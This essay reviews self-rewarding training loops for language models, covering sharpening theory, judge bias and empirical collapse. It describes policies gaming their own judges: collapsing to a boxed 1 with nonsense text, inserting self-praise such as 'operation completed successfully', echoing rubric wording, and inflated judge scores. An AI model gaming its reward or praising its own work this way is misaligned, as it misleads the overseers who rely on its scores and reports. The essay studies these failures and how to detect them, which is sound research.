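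The analysis by He and colleagues excludes general self-rewarding methods such as Yuan and colleagues', and advice has no final answer to count. The table still applies loosely to advice if we replace the right answer with the one a person would endorse on reflection, and the most common answer with the kind of reply the judge ranks first. What matters then is how often the two coincide. In mathematics we can measure this with an answer key, but for advice we have to ask people which replies they endorse.

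### When probability is the reward

Some methods reward the model's confidence directly, by setting the reward for a response to its own log-probability, $r_t(x,y) = \log \pi_t(y\mid x)$. Since $\exp(\log \pi_t/\beta)$ is just $\pi_t^{1/\beta}$, the exact update becomes

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_t(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \pi_t(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)^{(1+1/\beta)^t}$$

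Each round raises every probability to a power and rescales. With $\beta = 1$, the power is two. If five responses start at 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10 for each of the other three, the most likely response rises to 0.57, 0.75, 0.91 and 0.99 over four rounds. Its probability is lower than under majority voting for the first three rounds but higher in the fourth, because the reward gap between it and the others widens as the probabilities move apart.

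Raising probabilities to a power never changes their order, so the response that was most probable before training remains the most probable afterwards, and its probability increases. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) defines sharpening as any process that tilts a model towards responses with greater self-reward. When the reward is log-probability, an exact update only sharpens the model.

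Open-ended writing poses a further problem because the reward applies to exact wordings. Suppose a model writes a helpful reply 40% of the time, spread evenly over 1,000 wordings, and gives one stock refusal 1% of the time. Each helpful wording has a probability of 0.04%, so the refusal is the most probable single text, even though helpful replies together are 40 times as common. After one round of squaring the probabilities, helpful replies are only 1.6 times as common as the refusal. After two rounds, the refusal is about 390 times as common as all the helpful replies together. Majority voting avoids this in mathematics by counting each solution as a vote for its final answer, however it is worded. There is no equally obvious way to group letters or advice.

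### A guarantee about confidence

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct theory of such loops. It aims to explain why models like Yuan and colleagues' improve without outside feedback instead of degenerating. The reward is the model's log-probability, not a written grade, and the reference in each round is the previous model, so the exact version of the loop is the repeated raising to a power described above. (One of the paper's equations has $1/\beta$ in front of the penalty, but its proofs use $\beta$, as here.) The paper's contribution is to analyze the loop with limited data, when each round has $n$ examples, each made of a prompt and two sampled responses.

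The answer depends on how spread out the model's probabilities are. They measure this with a condition number,

$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

where $y_t^*(x)$ is the response that model $t$ finds most probable. If that response has a probability of 0.40 on every prompt, $\kappa_t$ is 2.5. It grows very quickly with length. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about one in 38,000.

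Fu and colleagues first prove a limit on what a single round can achieve. They count a prompt as a failure if the new model gives its own most probable response a probability of one half or less. In the worst case they can construct, the failure rate after one round is at least of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could choose between. When $\kappa_0\log|\Pi|$ is about as large as $n$, no method can reliably succeed in one round. Yuan and colleagues trained on 3,964 pairs in their first round, far fewer than 38,000, and their answers ran to well over 100 tokens.

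This is a worst case and doesn't prove that their model was failing. It does suggest that Fu and colleagues' idea of success is odd for long answers, since a good writer of condolence letters wouldn't write the same letter, word for word, more than half the time.

Their main theorem covers $T$ rounds. Up to constants and logarithms, the share of prompts on which the final model gives its most probable response a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most

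$$\frac{1}{\gamma\,\delta\sqrt{n}}\left[q^{\,T-1}\sqrt{\kappa_0} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{c}}\right], \qquad q = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sqrt{nc}}}$$

Here $c$ is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence assigns to its most probable response on any prompt, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between that response and the runner-up. The bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so quadrupling the number of examples per round halves it. The term with $\kappa_0$ also shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that self-rewarding works because a poor starting model matters less with each round.

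But the fading term cannot exceed the $1/\sqrt{c}$ that stays, because the starting model is one of the models that $c$ covers, so $\kappa_0$ is at most $1/c$. With $c = 0.01$, $\kappa_0 = 100$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the bracket is 20 after one round, 13 after two and 10.9 after three, and it never falls below 10. Rounds after the first can at most halve the bound. Fu and colleagues discuss a case where $\kappa_0$ dominates after the first round, but their definition of $c$ rules that case out. The true failure rate could improve by more than the bound does, though the theorem gives no reason to expect this.

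The bigger difficulty is that the theorem guarantees only that the final model will be confident in its own most probable response. It involves no human label, correct answer or measure of quality, so a model whose most probable response is flattery can satisfy it as easily as one whose most probable response is honest advice.

The proof also shows where that response comes from. Its first step bounds how often the updated model gives too little probability to the starting model's preferred response. The starting model's lack of confidence fades, but its preferences remain, and under exact updates they alone determine which response the loop ends up favoring. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds "are not aimed at fitting an external true preference", but they still call the end result alignment and describe the process as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own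 biases. The theorem doesn't support that description, because with exact updates the loop only amplifies the starting model's ranking.

They also cite experiments, including Yuan and colleagues', as showing the quick early gains and later plateau that their theory predicts. But Yuan and colleagues' win rate rose by 5.4 points in the first round of self-reward and 5.1 in the second, so these results don't show a plateau. The judge in that experiment also wrote grades against a rubric, which means it could rank a less probable answer above a more probable one. The theorem doesn't cover that case, which matters most for human preferences.

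### Can a closed loop learn what people want?

There is a more general argument that applies to any judge. Let $H$ stand for the facts about what people want, $M_0$ for the starting model and $M_T$ for the model after $T$ rounds. In a fully closed loop, $M_T$ depends only on $M_0$, on random numbers, and on prompts and rules that nobody chose with $H$ in mind. It follows that

$$I(H; M_T) \le I(H; M_0)$$

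where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. This is the data-processing inequality from information theory. Reworking a record cannot add information about what it records, and the loop only reworks what the starting model already contains. He and colleagues reach a similar conclusion less formally. They argue that rewards from a model's own probabilities are limited by what the model already knows.

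Few real loops are that closed, because people still write the rubrics and prompts and discard bad runs. Yuan and colleagues' figures fit the argument fairly well, since their judge improved mostly from human-ranked examples and only slightly from self-reward.

The best reply is that the inequality limits only information, and a model can become more useful without gaining any. The number 8,051 already determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, so working them out adds no information, but it helps anyone who needs them. Likewise, a model may contain a lot of information about what people want that doesn't show in its writing. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* calls this hidden knowledge. A model's self-reward often tracks the quality of a response, but responses that earn a high self-reward are computationally hard to produce. Training can then use the model's ability to recognise good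 answers to make it better at writing them.

This works when judging an answer is easier than writing one. In Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, finding an expression that works can take a long search, while checking one takes a line of arithmetic. He and colleagues trained small models on their own judgments of their Countdown answers, and one with 1.7 billion parameters, already trained to follow instructions, improved from just over 60% to over 80%. A closed loop can therefore produce better answers without new information, so the argument from information doesn't show that self-reward is useless.

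This probably extends to human intent to some extent. Many people can tell that a message sounds curt without being able to write a warm one, and pretraining text is full of people reacting to what others wrote. A model could well be better at recognising a tactful reply than at producing one on the first try.

For other parts of human intent, judging an answer may be as hard as writing one. Whether someone would endorse a piece of advice on reflection, unlike whether a sum is correct, depends on their circumstances and on what happens when they follow it. If a model writes a false paragraph about a neighbour's legal duties because it has the law wrong, it also has the law wrong when it grades the paragraph, so self-reward has no gap between judging and writing to exploit.

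When a model judges better than it writes, training on its own judgments closes the gap. Once it reliably writes what its judge ranks highest, more rounds can make it more confident but not better by the judge's standard. In Yuan and colleagues' results, the model's writing seems to catch up with its judging, though some of the apparent improvement may come from padded answers.

### When someone outside the loop chooses

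If a closed loop can't learn anything new about people, the obvious remedy is to let people choose among the model's outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when models are repeatedly trained on outputs chosen this way. Its example is Midjourney, an image generator that offers four images for a prompt and lets the user pick one to enlarge. The enlarged images went into a public dataset that later models may train on.

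In their model, a user sees $K$ outputs and picks each with a probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is how much the user values it. This is the Bradley-Terry formula extended to more than two options. The next model simply learns to imitate the chosen outputs and never sees the rejected ones. When $K$ is very large, one round gives

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

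which is the KL-penalised solution with $\beta = 1$. Repeating it for $t$ rounds is equivalent to a single run of RLHF with $\beta = 1/t$. Ten rounds of picking winners therefore push as hard as $\beta = 0.1$. Smaller values of $K$ are gentler, since no output's probability can grow more than $K$-fold in a round.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the loop ends with all its probability on the highest-valued outputs that the starting model could produce, in their original proportions. Human choices determine which outputs those are, which is a great advantage over self-reward. The model still loses variety, and it can't reach anything that the starting model never produces. The loop also uses a single reward $r$, so its outputs come to reflect the taste of whoever does the choosing. Ferbach and colleagues note that a mostly Western, educated and well-off group rated the images in one widely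 used dataset.

The same formula can be used with a frozen judge in place of the user. Suppose the model starts out equally likely to write each of the four replies about the neighbour's gutters, and the judge gives them average scores of 3.67, 4.67, 3.33 and 2.33. The long guide with the false legal paragraph, which the judge mistakenly scores one point above the next-best reply, makes up 58% of the model's replies after one round and 94% after three.

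Mixing real examples or samples from the starting model into each round's training data limits this. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the loop then stays within a fixed KL divergence of that reference data, while the average of $e^r$ still ends up above its starting level. The proof requires the chosen outputs to make up less than $1/K$ of the training mix when users choose between $K$ outputs. With four outputs to choose from, more than three quarters of the mix must therefore be reference data, and if the chosen outputs make up a sixth, the divergence never exceeds 0.92. The guarantee limits how far the model moves but doesn't establish that it moves towards what people want.

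One of their experiments is close to self-reward. They trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as planes and cats, and then retrained it on its own outputs. The reward used to choose those outputs was an image classifier's confidence in its label, whatever the class. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, so the mix became steadily more uneven as the reward went up. When they mixed in real pictures, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the reward still rose before levelling off. A language model that is more confident about some kinds of reply could plausibly drift in the same way, although generating small pictures is very different from giving advice.

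Real data helps less when the people choosing between outputs want to do damage. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports experiments, also on CIFAR-10, in which some of the choices were malicious. Adding real pictures moved the outputs back towards the real mix, but a limited amount was not enough to defend the model.

The effect of a verifier's mistakes depends on whether they are random or consistent. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) compares training on unchecked and verifier-filtered synthetic data for arithmetic tasks. Training on 10 million unchecked examples, 50 times the size of the original training set, produced a model worse than the one that had generated them. Filtering with a perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy. The new model overtook the old one when verifier quality reached about 0.6, on a scale where 0.5 means random selection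 and 1 means perfect checking. This suggests that a mediocre verifier can be good enough. But the noisy verifier in that experiment made its mistakes at random, and random mistakes partly cancel out over millions of examples. The mistakes of a judge that always overrates long answers would not cancel out, because they all favor the same kind of answer.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies mistakes of that second, systematic kind. Its proofs concern linear regression, where the task is to estimate unknown coefficients. The verifier has its own estimate of the coefficients, which may be off, and accepts a synthetic data point only if it lies close enough to what that estimate predicts. The model then retrains on the accepted points. In the first round, filtering removes noise but introduces the verifier's bias, so the model's estimate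 improves if the bias is small enough. Over many rounds, with ever more data, the model's estimate converges to the verifier's. A stricter verifier speeds up this convergence without changing the final estimate.

A simple example shows why early success can mislead. Suppose the true value is 0, the verifier's estimate is 1, the model's estimate starts at −3, and each round halves the gap between the two estimates. The model's estimates are then −3, −1, 0, 0.5 and 0.75, approaching 1. The model is exactly right after two rounds and every later round makes it worse, but the verifier would score every round as an improvement.

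Yi and colleagues found the same early gains and later plateau in image generation as in regression. They trained a generator of handwritten digits on 500 real images and retrained it 40 times, each time on the 10% of its outputs that a verifier rated most realistic. On a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, the generator reached 21.17, not far from the 17.56 of one trained on 60,000 real images. With verifiers trained on fewer real images, quality plateaued earlier or even declined.

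Yi and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model to summarise news, and its scores again rose and then levelled off over 15 rounds. The verifier in that test compared each summary with a human-written one, so it had something close to an answer key. They acknowledge that for natural language a single true model may not exist.

If their result carries over even roughly, a loop with a frozen judge converges on the answers the judge rates highest, and more rounds will not remove the gap between those ratings and human intent. Their proofs assume a fixed verifier. If the judge changes as the model trains, the endpoint can move too, and neither their theorem nor Ferbach and colleagues' covers that case.

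Users' tastes can also change as they are exposed to a model's outputs, and Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) model this in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. If the model trains only on what users pick, the loop settles on a single output, which depends on what had an early advantage. With a large enough share of reference data, the loop settles on the same mixture wherever it starts. Changing tastes are a problem for checking the judge as well as for training. If users have grown used to a model's habits, fresh human judgements of its outputs could agree with the judge almost perfectly, even though the same people would have objected a year earlier.

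## Recognising when the model games its own judgement

A self-rewarding loop tends towards whatever its judge rates highest. A developer sees the score rise whether the answers are improving or the policy has learned to produce something the judge overrates. An answer key separates the two cases in mathematics, where several teams have run such loops until they failed. Some of the warning signs they found don't depend on the key, so they are worth looking for in essays and advice as well.

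### Why training finds the judge's mistakes

A judge's score is the real quality of an answer plus an error. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed across a model's answers to one prompt, with standard deviations of 1 point and 0.5 points. On average, the top-scoring answer of four then scores 1.15 points above the mean. Of that lead, 0.92 points are real quality and 0.23 come from overrating, so training on the winner is well worth it.

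But training also makes the answers more alike in quality. If the standard deviation of quality shrinks to 0.25, the winner leads by only 0.58 points, and 0.46 of those, about four-fifths, come from the judge overrating it, even though the judge is as accurate as before. This is one reason early rounds can help a great deal while later rounds mostly train the policy on the judge's errors.

The biases that matter in the model's judgement are consistent ones, such as a preference for long answers, because gradient descent raises the probability of whatever the winning answers have in common. The policy can therefore learn to exploit these biases without any plan to deceive.

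A live judge adds a second problem because it changes with the policy. An update that makes long answers more likely also changes the weights used for grading, and the model may then rate long answers even higher. Majority voting is the extreme example, since the policy's own answers set the standard.

### A loop that ran until it broke

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, followed such a loop from its early gains to its collapse. They started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics. At each step, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems, and a majority vote among the 32 set the reward. The only other influence was a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, so a divergence of 100 would have incurred a penalty of 0.1.

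The team trained the model separately on three sets of problems. The first had 12,000 problems from MATH, a standard collection of competition questions, and the second had 919 from past years of AIME, an American school competition. The third, DAPO, had 17,398 problems, mostly from a website for competition training, and was the hardest for the model. The team tested on the 2024 and 2025 AIME papers and a set of problems from AMC, an easier competition.

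Self-training roughly doubled the model's accuracy at its peak, whichever set it trained on. With MATH and AIME, the peak matched that of a model trained on the correct answers, within statistical uncertainty. With DAPO, self-training reached about 75% of the final performance of a model trained on them.

Accuracy in the DAPO run peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while the model trained on correct answers kept improving. At 16 problems a step, the model had seen at most about 55% of the problems by the peak, so the fall was not caused by repeating the same problems too many times.

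As accuracy collapsed, the self-reward and the KL divergence from the starting model suddenly jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with a few incoherent words or symbols followed by a boxed 1 as the final answer. For example, its whole response to a question about perfect squares was "espionage" and a boxed 1.

All of this was visible without an answer key. The jump in self-reward was more telling than a rise alone, because self-reward also climbs while the model is really improving. The repeated answer was an even clearer sign, since unrelated problems shouldn't share a solution, and a developer could have found it by reading five outputs.

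The text could become incoherent because the reward depended only on the final answer, and little apart from a weak KL penalty kept the preceding text sensible. Self-reward sharpens a model towards answers it already favours, but the model can assign very high probability to its final answer even when the text before it is close to random.

DAPO broke the model sooner than the easier sets did. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on hard problems it is easier for the model to abandon its existing knowledge and pursue agreement among its answers than to learn the task. The size of the reward is consistent with this. Switching to a constant answer raises the model's reward from 0.3 to 1 on a hard problem where 30% of its solutions agree, but only from 0.9 to 1 on an easy problem where 90% agree.

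Training on the easier MATH problems delayed the collapse, but it still happened when training went on for more than two passes through the data. The team repeated the experiments with Qwen3-14B-Base, a model twice the size that had no further training after pretraining. Training stayed stable on MATH, gave mixed results on AIME and collapsed on DAPO.

### What prevented the collapse

The simplest remedy was to stop training when accuracy peaked. To find the peak, Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and checked the model's answers against the correct ones. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so any of them would have worked. A small labelled set was enough because the failure was large and affected every kind of problem at once. Held-out algebra questions would be much less useful for detecting a change that affected only, say, medical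 advice.

Early stopping preserves the gains but prevents further improvement. The team also tried taking labels from the original model instead of the current one. They collected the original model's votes on each problem before training began, then trained on the stored results. Training became much more stable, and accuracy was comparable to the best reached with labels from the current model.

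With stored labels, answering 1 to everything earns a reward only on problems where the original vote was 1, so the policy can no longer raise its score by changing the labels. Testing stored labels against updated ones is close to the comparison missing from Yuan and colleagues' work on written grades. In this case, updating the labels brought little benefit and considerable instability. Stored labels protect against collapse, but they keep every mistake in the original vote, and the policy can still learn those mistakes.

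The third remedy was to train on only the easiest third of DAPO. The team chose these problems either by how often the original model got them right or, without needing an answer key, by how strongly its answers agreed with each other. Neither version collapsed over three passes, and both did about as well as training on all of DAPO with correct answers. The self-reward soon settled at around 0.9, which left little to gain from a shortcut. But three passes over a third of the data take no more steps than one pass over all of it, and the team acknowledge that longer training could still cause collapse.

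Later methods build similar protections into the reward. *RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2026) penalises overconfident answers and prompts on which the model's answers rarely agree, instead of trusting a narrow majority. *Co-rewarding* compares answers across reworded versions of a question, or takes labels from a teacher model that changes more slowly than the policy. These measures make the easy shortcuts harder to take, but they still depend on the model's own answers to decide what is right.

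### Five rewards and how each one failed

A single collapse could result from poorly chosen settings. To test this, He et al. tuned the settings separately for each of five rewards that a model can compute from its own outputs. They mostly used Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small pretrained model, and about 17,000 DAPO problems. The runs ended in three ways.

| Reward | What earns a high score | How training failed |
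|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | A final answer that matches the most common one | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform, on average | Gradual decline |
| Probability | A high probability for the response as a whole | Very short answers |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability for the tokens written | Repetition |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about each next token | Repetition |

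The short answers arise because the reward is the product of the token probabilities, so each extra token lowers it. A response of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 12%. A careful solution of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.98, has a probability of under 2%. The model is more confident about every token of the longer response, but the shorter one earns nearly seven times the reward.

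Averaging removes that bias but introduces one towards repetition, because repeated text is very easy to predict. Suppose the first 100 tokens of a response have an average log-probability of −0.5. If the model then repeats a phrase for 900 tokens at −0.01 each, the average for the whole response rises to about −0.06, even though the solution is no better.

Both failures are easy to see in a chart of response length or in the text itself. Failures with majority voting and self-certainty are harder to catch because the decline is slower and the outputs look normal for longer. In He and colleagues' comparison with correct answers, majority voting kept pace at first and sometimes did better. Then its reward kept rising while test accuracy fell.

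The model's entropy, a measure of how uncertain it is about its next token, also fell faster than it did in training on correct answers. The 7B model collapsed in the opposite direction, into near-random text. A developer who watches only for falling entropy could therefore miss that kind of collapse, and one who stops when entropy first falls would lose useful training.

He and colleagues varied four settings:

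- **Temperature**, which controls how random the sampled answers are. For majority voting, low values made training unstable, and a high value delayed the trouble but lowered the peak. Most of the other rewards held out longer at the high value.
- **Mini-batch size**, which sets how many updates the model makes before it writes fresh answers. With the smallest size, majority voting collapsed within 20 steps, because most updates used rewards computed for an earlier version of the model.
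- **The KL penalty.** With a coefficient of 0.005, it delayed the collapse of majority voting by about 40 steps and made training more erratic.
- **The number of answers per problem.** With 32 answers, majority voting collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 it collapsed within 220. With eight or fewer it lasted a full pass through the data, which takes about 270 steps.

The last result is surprising because a vote of 32 identifies the model's most common answer more reliably than a vote of eight. But when that answer is wrong, the larger vote is no closer to the truth, and a clearer majority pushes training more strongly towards the error.

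Even when the team combined the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. They conclude that collapse is inevitable and that tuning only changes when it happens. That goes a little beyond the evidence, because most of the experiments used one small model and self-certainty was a partial exception. Changes in batch size or in the number of answers barely affected it, and with the KL penalty it didn't collapse, though it didn't improve much either.

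That exception may only reflect the length of the runs. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that with prolonged training, self-certainty collapsed in every setting tested. Majority voting helped only the models specialised for mathematics. A general three-billion-parameter model improved on science questions at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as its outputs converged on a single response. The pattern is therefore not limited to mathematics, although science questions also have an answer key.

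### What changes on a single problem

To see how a trajectory-level entropy reward affects individual answers, He and colleagues trained the small model on 25 MATH problems, one at a time, for 100 passes each. In 22 cases, training didn't change whether the model's preferred final answer was correct, and only made the model more confident in it. Of the other three, two went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

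This fits the theory that self-reward sharpens what a model already prefers. With only 25 problems, the true rate of change could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, so 12% is only a rough estimate. The outcome depended on whether the highest-reward response was usually correct. On the problem that went from right to wrong, the highest-reward response had alternated between correct and incorrect.

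The team then trained the model on six problems where the highest-reward response was mostly wrong, again one at a time, and tested it on two other problems. Its answers to both went from wrong to right. The team takes this as a sign that sharpening can generalise even when the training answers are wrong. But training had already corrected both test problems in the first experiment, so the team chose cases where sharpening was known to help. Choosing the test problems at random would have been fairer.

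Another of their measures, reward accuracy, is the share of self-assigned rewards that match the ones an answer key would give. It can be high even when the majority answer is wrong. Suppose all eight of a model's answers to a problem are wrong and only two of them agree. Those two are wrongly rewarded and the other six correctly get nothing, so reward accuracy is 75%. If all eight later settle on the same wrong answer, reward accuracy drops to zero because every answer is now wrongly rewarded, even though the majority answer was already wrong before.

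He and colleagues use this drop as a quick test of how well a model would respond to ordinary reinforcement learning. They count the training steps with majority voting until reward accuracy falls below 1%. Among seven models, those that took longer to reach that point also gained more from training on correct answers. They present the test as needing no correct answers, but that can't be right, because reward accuracy is measured against those answers. A developer without an answer key could instead count the steps until the self-reward jumps, but that would be a different test.

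Training can succeed despite a temporary fall in reward accuracy. When the team had models check their own solutions to Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, reward accuracy dropped at around step 200 as the policy began to exploit the checker. It then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the true success rate rose throughout. The recovery was probably due to Countdown solutions being easy to check. The pretrained model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, so the wording of the judge's instructions mattered here too.

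### Why small training sets held up

The number of problems mattered more than most of the settings. He et al. trained with majority voting on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and led to reward hacking with 512 or more. When they ran the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, training never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512.

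In the smallest run, the model saw each problem 600 times, and its answers quickly became unanimous, leaving no more reward to gain and little pressure to change. The KL divergence from the starting model ended at only 0.057, about half the value with 512 problems. The researchers think a small set lets the model settle on an answer to each problem separately, while a large one pushes it to change how it answers in general.

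When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model directly on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 without using the answers, it settled on one answer per problem for nearly all of them. Its self-reward levelled off near the maximum, yet its accuracy stayed high. A self-reward close to 1 therefore doesn't prove that the model has collapsed. A clearer sign of collapse is the model giving the same answer to different problems.

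Stability doesn't mean that the labels were right. In one test, He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the vote. After the first 100 steps, none of the majority labels were correct, yet the model's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 improved. The model may simply have become more consistent, which helps wherever its most common answer is correct.

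This should worry anyone who plans to judge a self-rewarding loop by its benchmark scores, because a model could train on bad judgements about advice and still do better on a general test for unrelated reasons. The result is more encouraging for adapting a model to a narrow task with a few dozen examples than for building a public assistant, which has to handle far more kinds of request.

### When there is no answer key

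All of these experiments rewarded agreement or confidence, not a written judgement of quality. A judge with a rubric wouldn't give full marks to "espionage" and a boxed 1. An assistant gaming such a judge would more likely add a stock paragraph that fits almost any conversation, like the comforting boilerplate that Anthropic's models added when they were trained too long. Such answers read well, so the failure may never show up as a sudden jump.

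The most direct evidence comes from *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan et al., 2024), in which a language model revised essays using scores and comments from a judge that was the same underlying model. The judge's scores rose with revision, but human ratings didn't rise with them. The model's weights never changed, so repeated revision alone produced the gap. The size of the gap depended on the size of the model and on how much context the writer and the judge shared.

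Training on thousands of judgements differs from revising one essay, but it applies the same pressure much more strongly and makes the changes permanent. The judge's scores alone suggested steady improvement, and it took human readers to show otherwise.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a technical report from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a form of gaming that is much easier to spot. Its models simulate computer environments by predicting what the computer would show next after an action such as a terminal command or a tap on a phone screen. During reinforcement learning, a language model scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. A model judging its own outputs could reward the same tricks, though the judge here may not have been the policy itself.

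The policy learned to add praise for its own work to the predicted output, for example "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". It also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. Both behaviours raised the score without making the simulation more faithful.

The Qwen team responded in three ways. For some of the data, they wrote programs that check whether the prediction is correct and return yes or no, so praise can't change the result. They also had the judge sort the content by type. Output with only one right form has to match exactly, so praise there earns no reward. Finally, they extracted the prediction from the policy's text so the judge never saw the reasoning, where the policy might also praise itself.

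*Qwen-AgentWorld* describes these measures as effective and calls the rule-based reward a stable anchor, but that reward has fairly little weight. The judge's score runs from 5 to 25, the rule's is either 0 or 25, and the team weight them nine to one in the judge's favour. If they are combined as a weighted sum, failing the rule lowers the total by 2.5 points, while one extra point from the judge on every scale raises it by 4.5, so an overgenerous judge could still outweigh a failed check. The programs also cover only part of the data.

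This task is somewhere between mathematics and advice, since a real computer produces a true output to compare with. No program can check whether a letter of condolence is kind. Developers can write rules against particular tricks, as Moonshot did when it banned opening compliments, but only after someone notices them. Hiding the policy's reasoning from the judge is easier to apply to advice, because it doesn't require anyone to know the right answer or predict the next trick.

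### What to log

Most of the signs in the table below need no human labels. They work best when compared with earlier rounds of the same run on a fixed set of prompts, because absolute values differ widely between models and methods. For example, a self-reward of 0.9 was harmless on easy problems. When several signs change at once, it is sensible to pause training and read some outputs.

The label-free signs mainly help detect a model that has stopped doing the task, or one with a habit that someone thought to measure. They can't identify answers that are fluent and varied but wrong. If a model gradually becomes more confident in a wrong answer about a neighbour's legal duties, its response length, entropy and KL divergence may all look normal. In open-ended work, the absence of warnings is therefore weak evidence that the loop is anchored, and the only direct test is the one in the last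 row of the table.

| What to log each round | Pattern to look for | What it suggests | Visible without human labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average self-reward | A sudden jump after a steady rise | The policy may have found a shortcut | Yes |
| KL divergence from the starting model | A jump at the same time as the self-reward | The policy has moved far from its earlier behaviour | Yes |
| Final answers or stock passages across unrelated prompts | The same content appears everywhere | Collapse onto a template | Yes |
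| Entropy | A much faster fall than in earlier rounds, or a sudden surge | Excessive sharpening if it falls, incoherent text if it surges | Yes |
| Response length | Steady shrinking or growth that the prompts don't explain | A reward that favours brevity or padding | Yes |
| Share of repeated phrases within a response | A steady rise | Padding with predictable text | Yes |
| Self-praise and wording from the rubric | More frequent than in the first round | The policy is writing for the judge | Yes |
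| Scores from the live judge and a frozen copy on the same answers | A widening gap | The judge's standard has changed | Yes |
| Spread of scores among answers to one prompt | Close to zero | Little left to learn, or a judge that can't tell the answers apart | Yes |
| Accuracy on a small held-out set | A fall while the self-reward rises | Collapse, at least on that kind of task | No, it needs an answer key |
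| Agreement between the judge and fresh human comparisons of current answers | A fall relative to how often people agree with each other | The loop is no longer anchored | No |

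## Checking the judge: bias, calibration and unfamiliar outputs

A self-rewarding loop can also fail without triggering any of the label-free signs in that log. Answers can stay fluent and varied, training can stay stable, and benchmark results can keep improving while the judge's scores become less informative about what people prefer. The best-documented example comes from an attempt to improve the judge.

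### A judge for the judge

Yuan and colleagues' loop trains only on pairs of answers, so any improvement in the model's grading is a side effect. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained the grading directly. They used one small model from Meta, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in three roles. The actor answers prompts, the judge scores the answers, and the meta-judge compares two of the judge's judgements of the same answer and picks the more accurate one.

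In each round, the actor wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and the judge graded every answer 11 times with Yuan and colleagues' five-point rubric. The team used the average scores to pair answers much as before. For each prompt, they also took the answer whose 11 scores varied most and had the meta-judge compare that answer's judgements two at a time, in both orders, for up to 110 comparisons. They converted the results into Elo ratings, paired the best-rated judgement with the worst, and used DPO to train the model on the answer pairs and the judgement pairs. The only human preference data they added was the judging examples used before the first round.

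Over four rounds, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for answer length, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. The same loop without a meta-judge reached 35.5%, so ordinary self-reward accounts for most of the gain, and training the judge adds about four points. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder questions, the final score was 29.1% with the meta-judge and 27.3% without it. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so the difference could be due to chance. GPT-4 models graded both benchmarks.

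### What happened to the judge

One round of training made the meta-judge much worse at its job. When two judgements gave different scores, it chose the one with the higher score 63.04% of the time before that round and 97.68% of the time after it. Training on those choices teaches the judge to give higher scores, whether or not the answers deserve them. The judge's average score for answers by the original model rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 in two rounds. Those answers were written before any of this training, so the rise came from the grading.

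Adding half a point to every score would not change the preference pairs, because they depend only on which answer scores higher. But when scores crowd near the top of the scale, the order becomes less reliable. The four invented answers about the neighbour's gutters scored 3.67, 4.67, 3.33 and 2.33. If the judge moved every score four-fifths of the way to 5, they would become 4.73, 4.93, 4.67 and 4.47. The order would be the same, but the best answer would lead the next by 0.2 points instead of a full point, and ordinary variation between gradings could easily reverse their order. Wu and colleagues' judge gave scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although the rubric awards whole points. This compensated a little for the crowding, but the team still report that the judge became less able to tell answers apart.

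The meta-judge also developed a strong position bias, a tendency to choose an option because of where it appears. Between judgements with the same score, it chose the first one shown 47.79% of the time before training and 87.75% after one round. The team had already tried to correct for this by giving less weight to wins from the favoured position. If 88% of wins come from the first position, a win there counts for 0.12 and a win from the second position for 0.88. This removes the systematic advantage, but if the meta-judge picks whichever judgement comes first in both orders, the two tie and the comparison doesn't show which is better.

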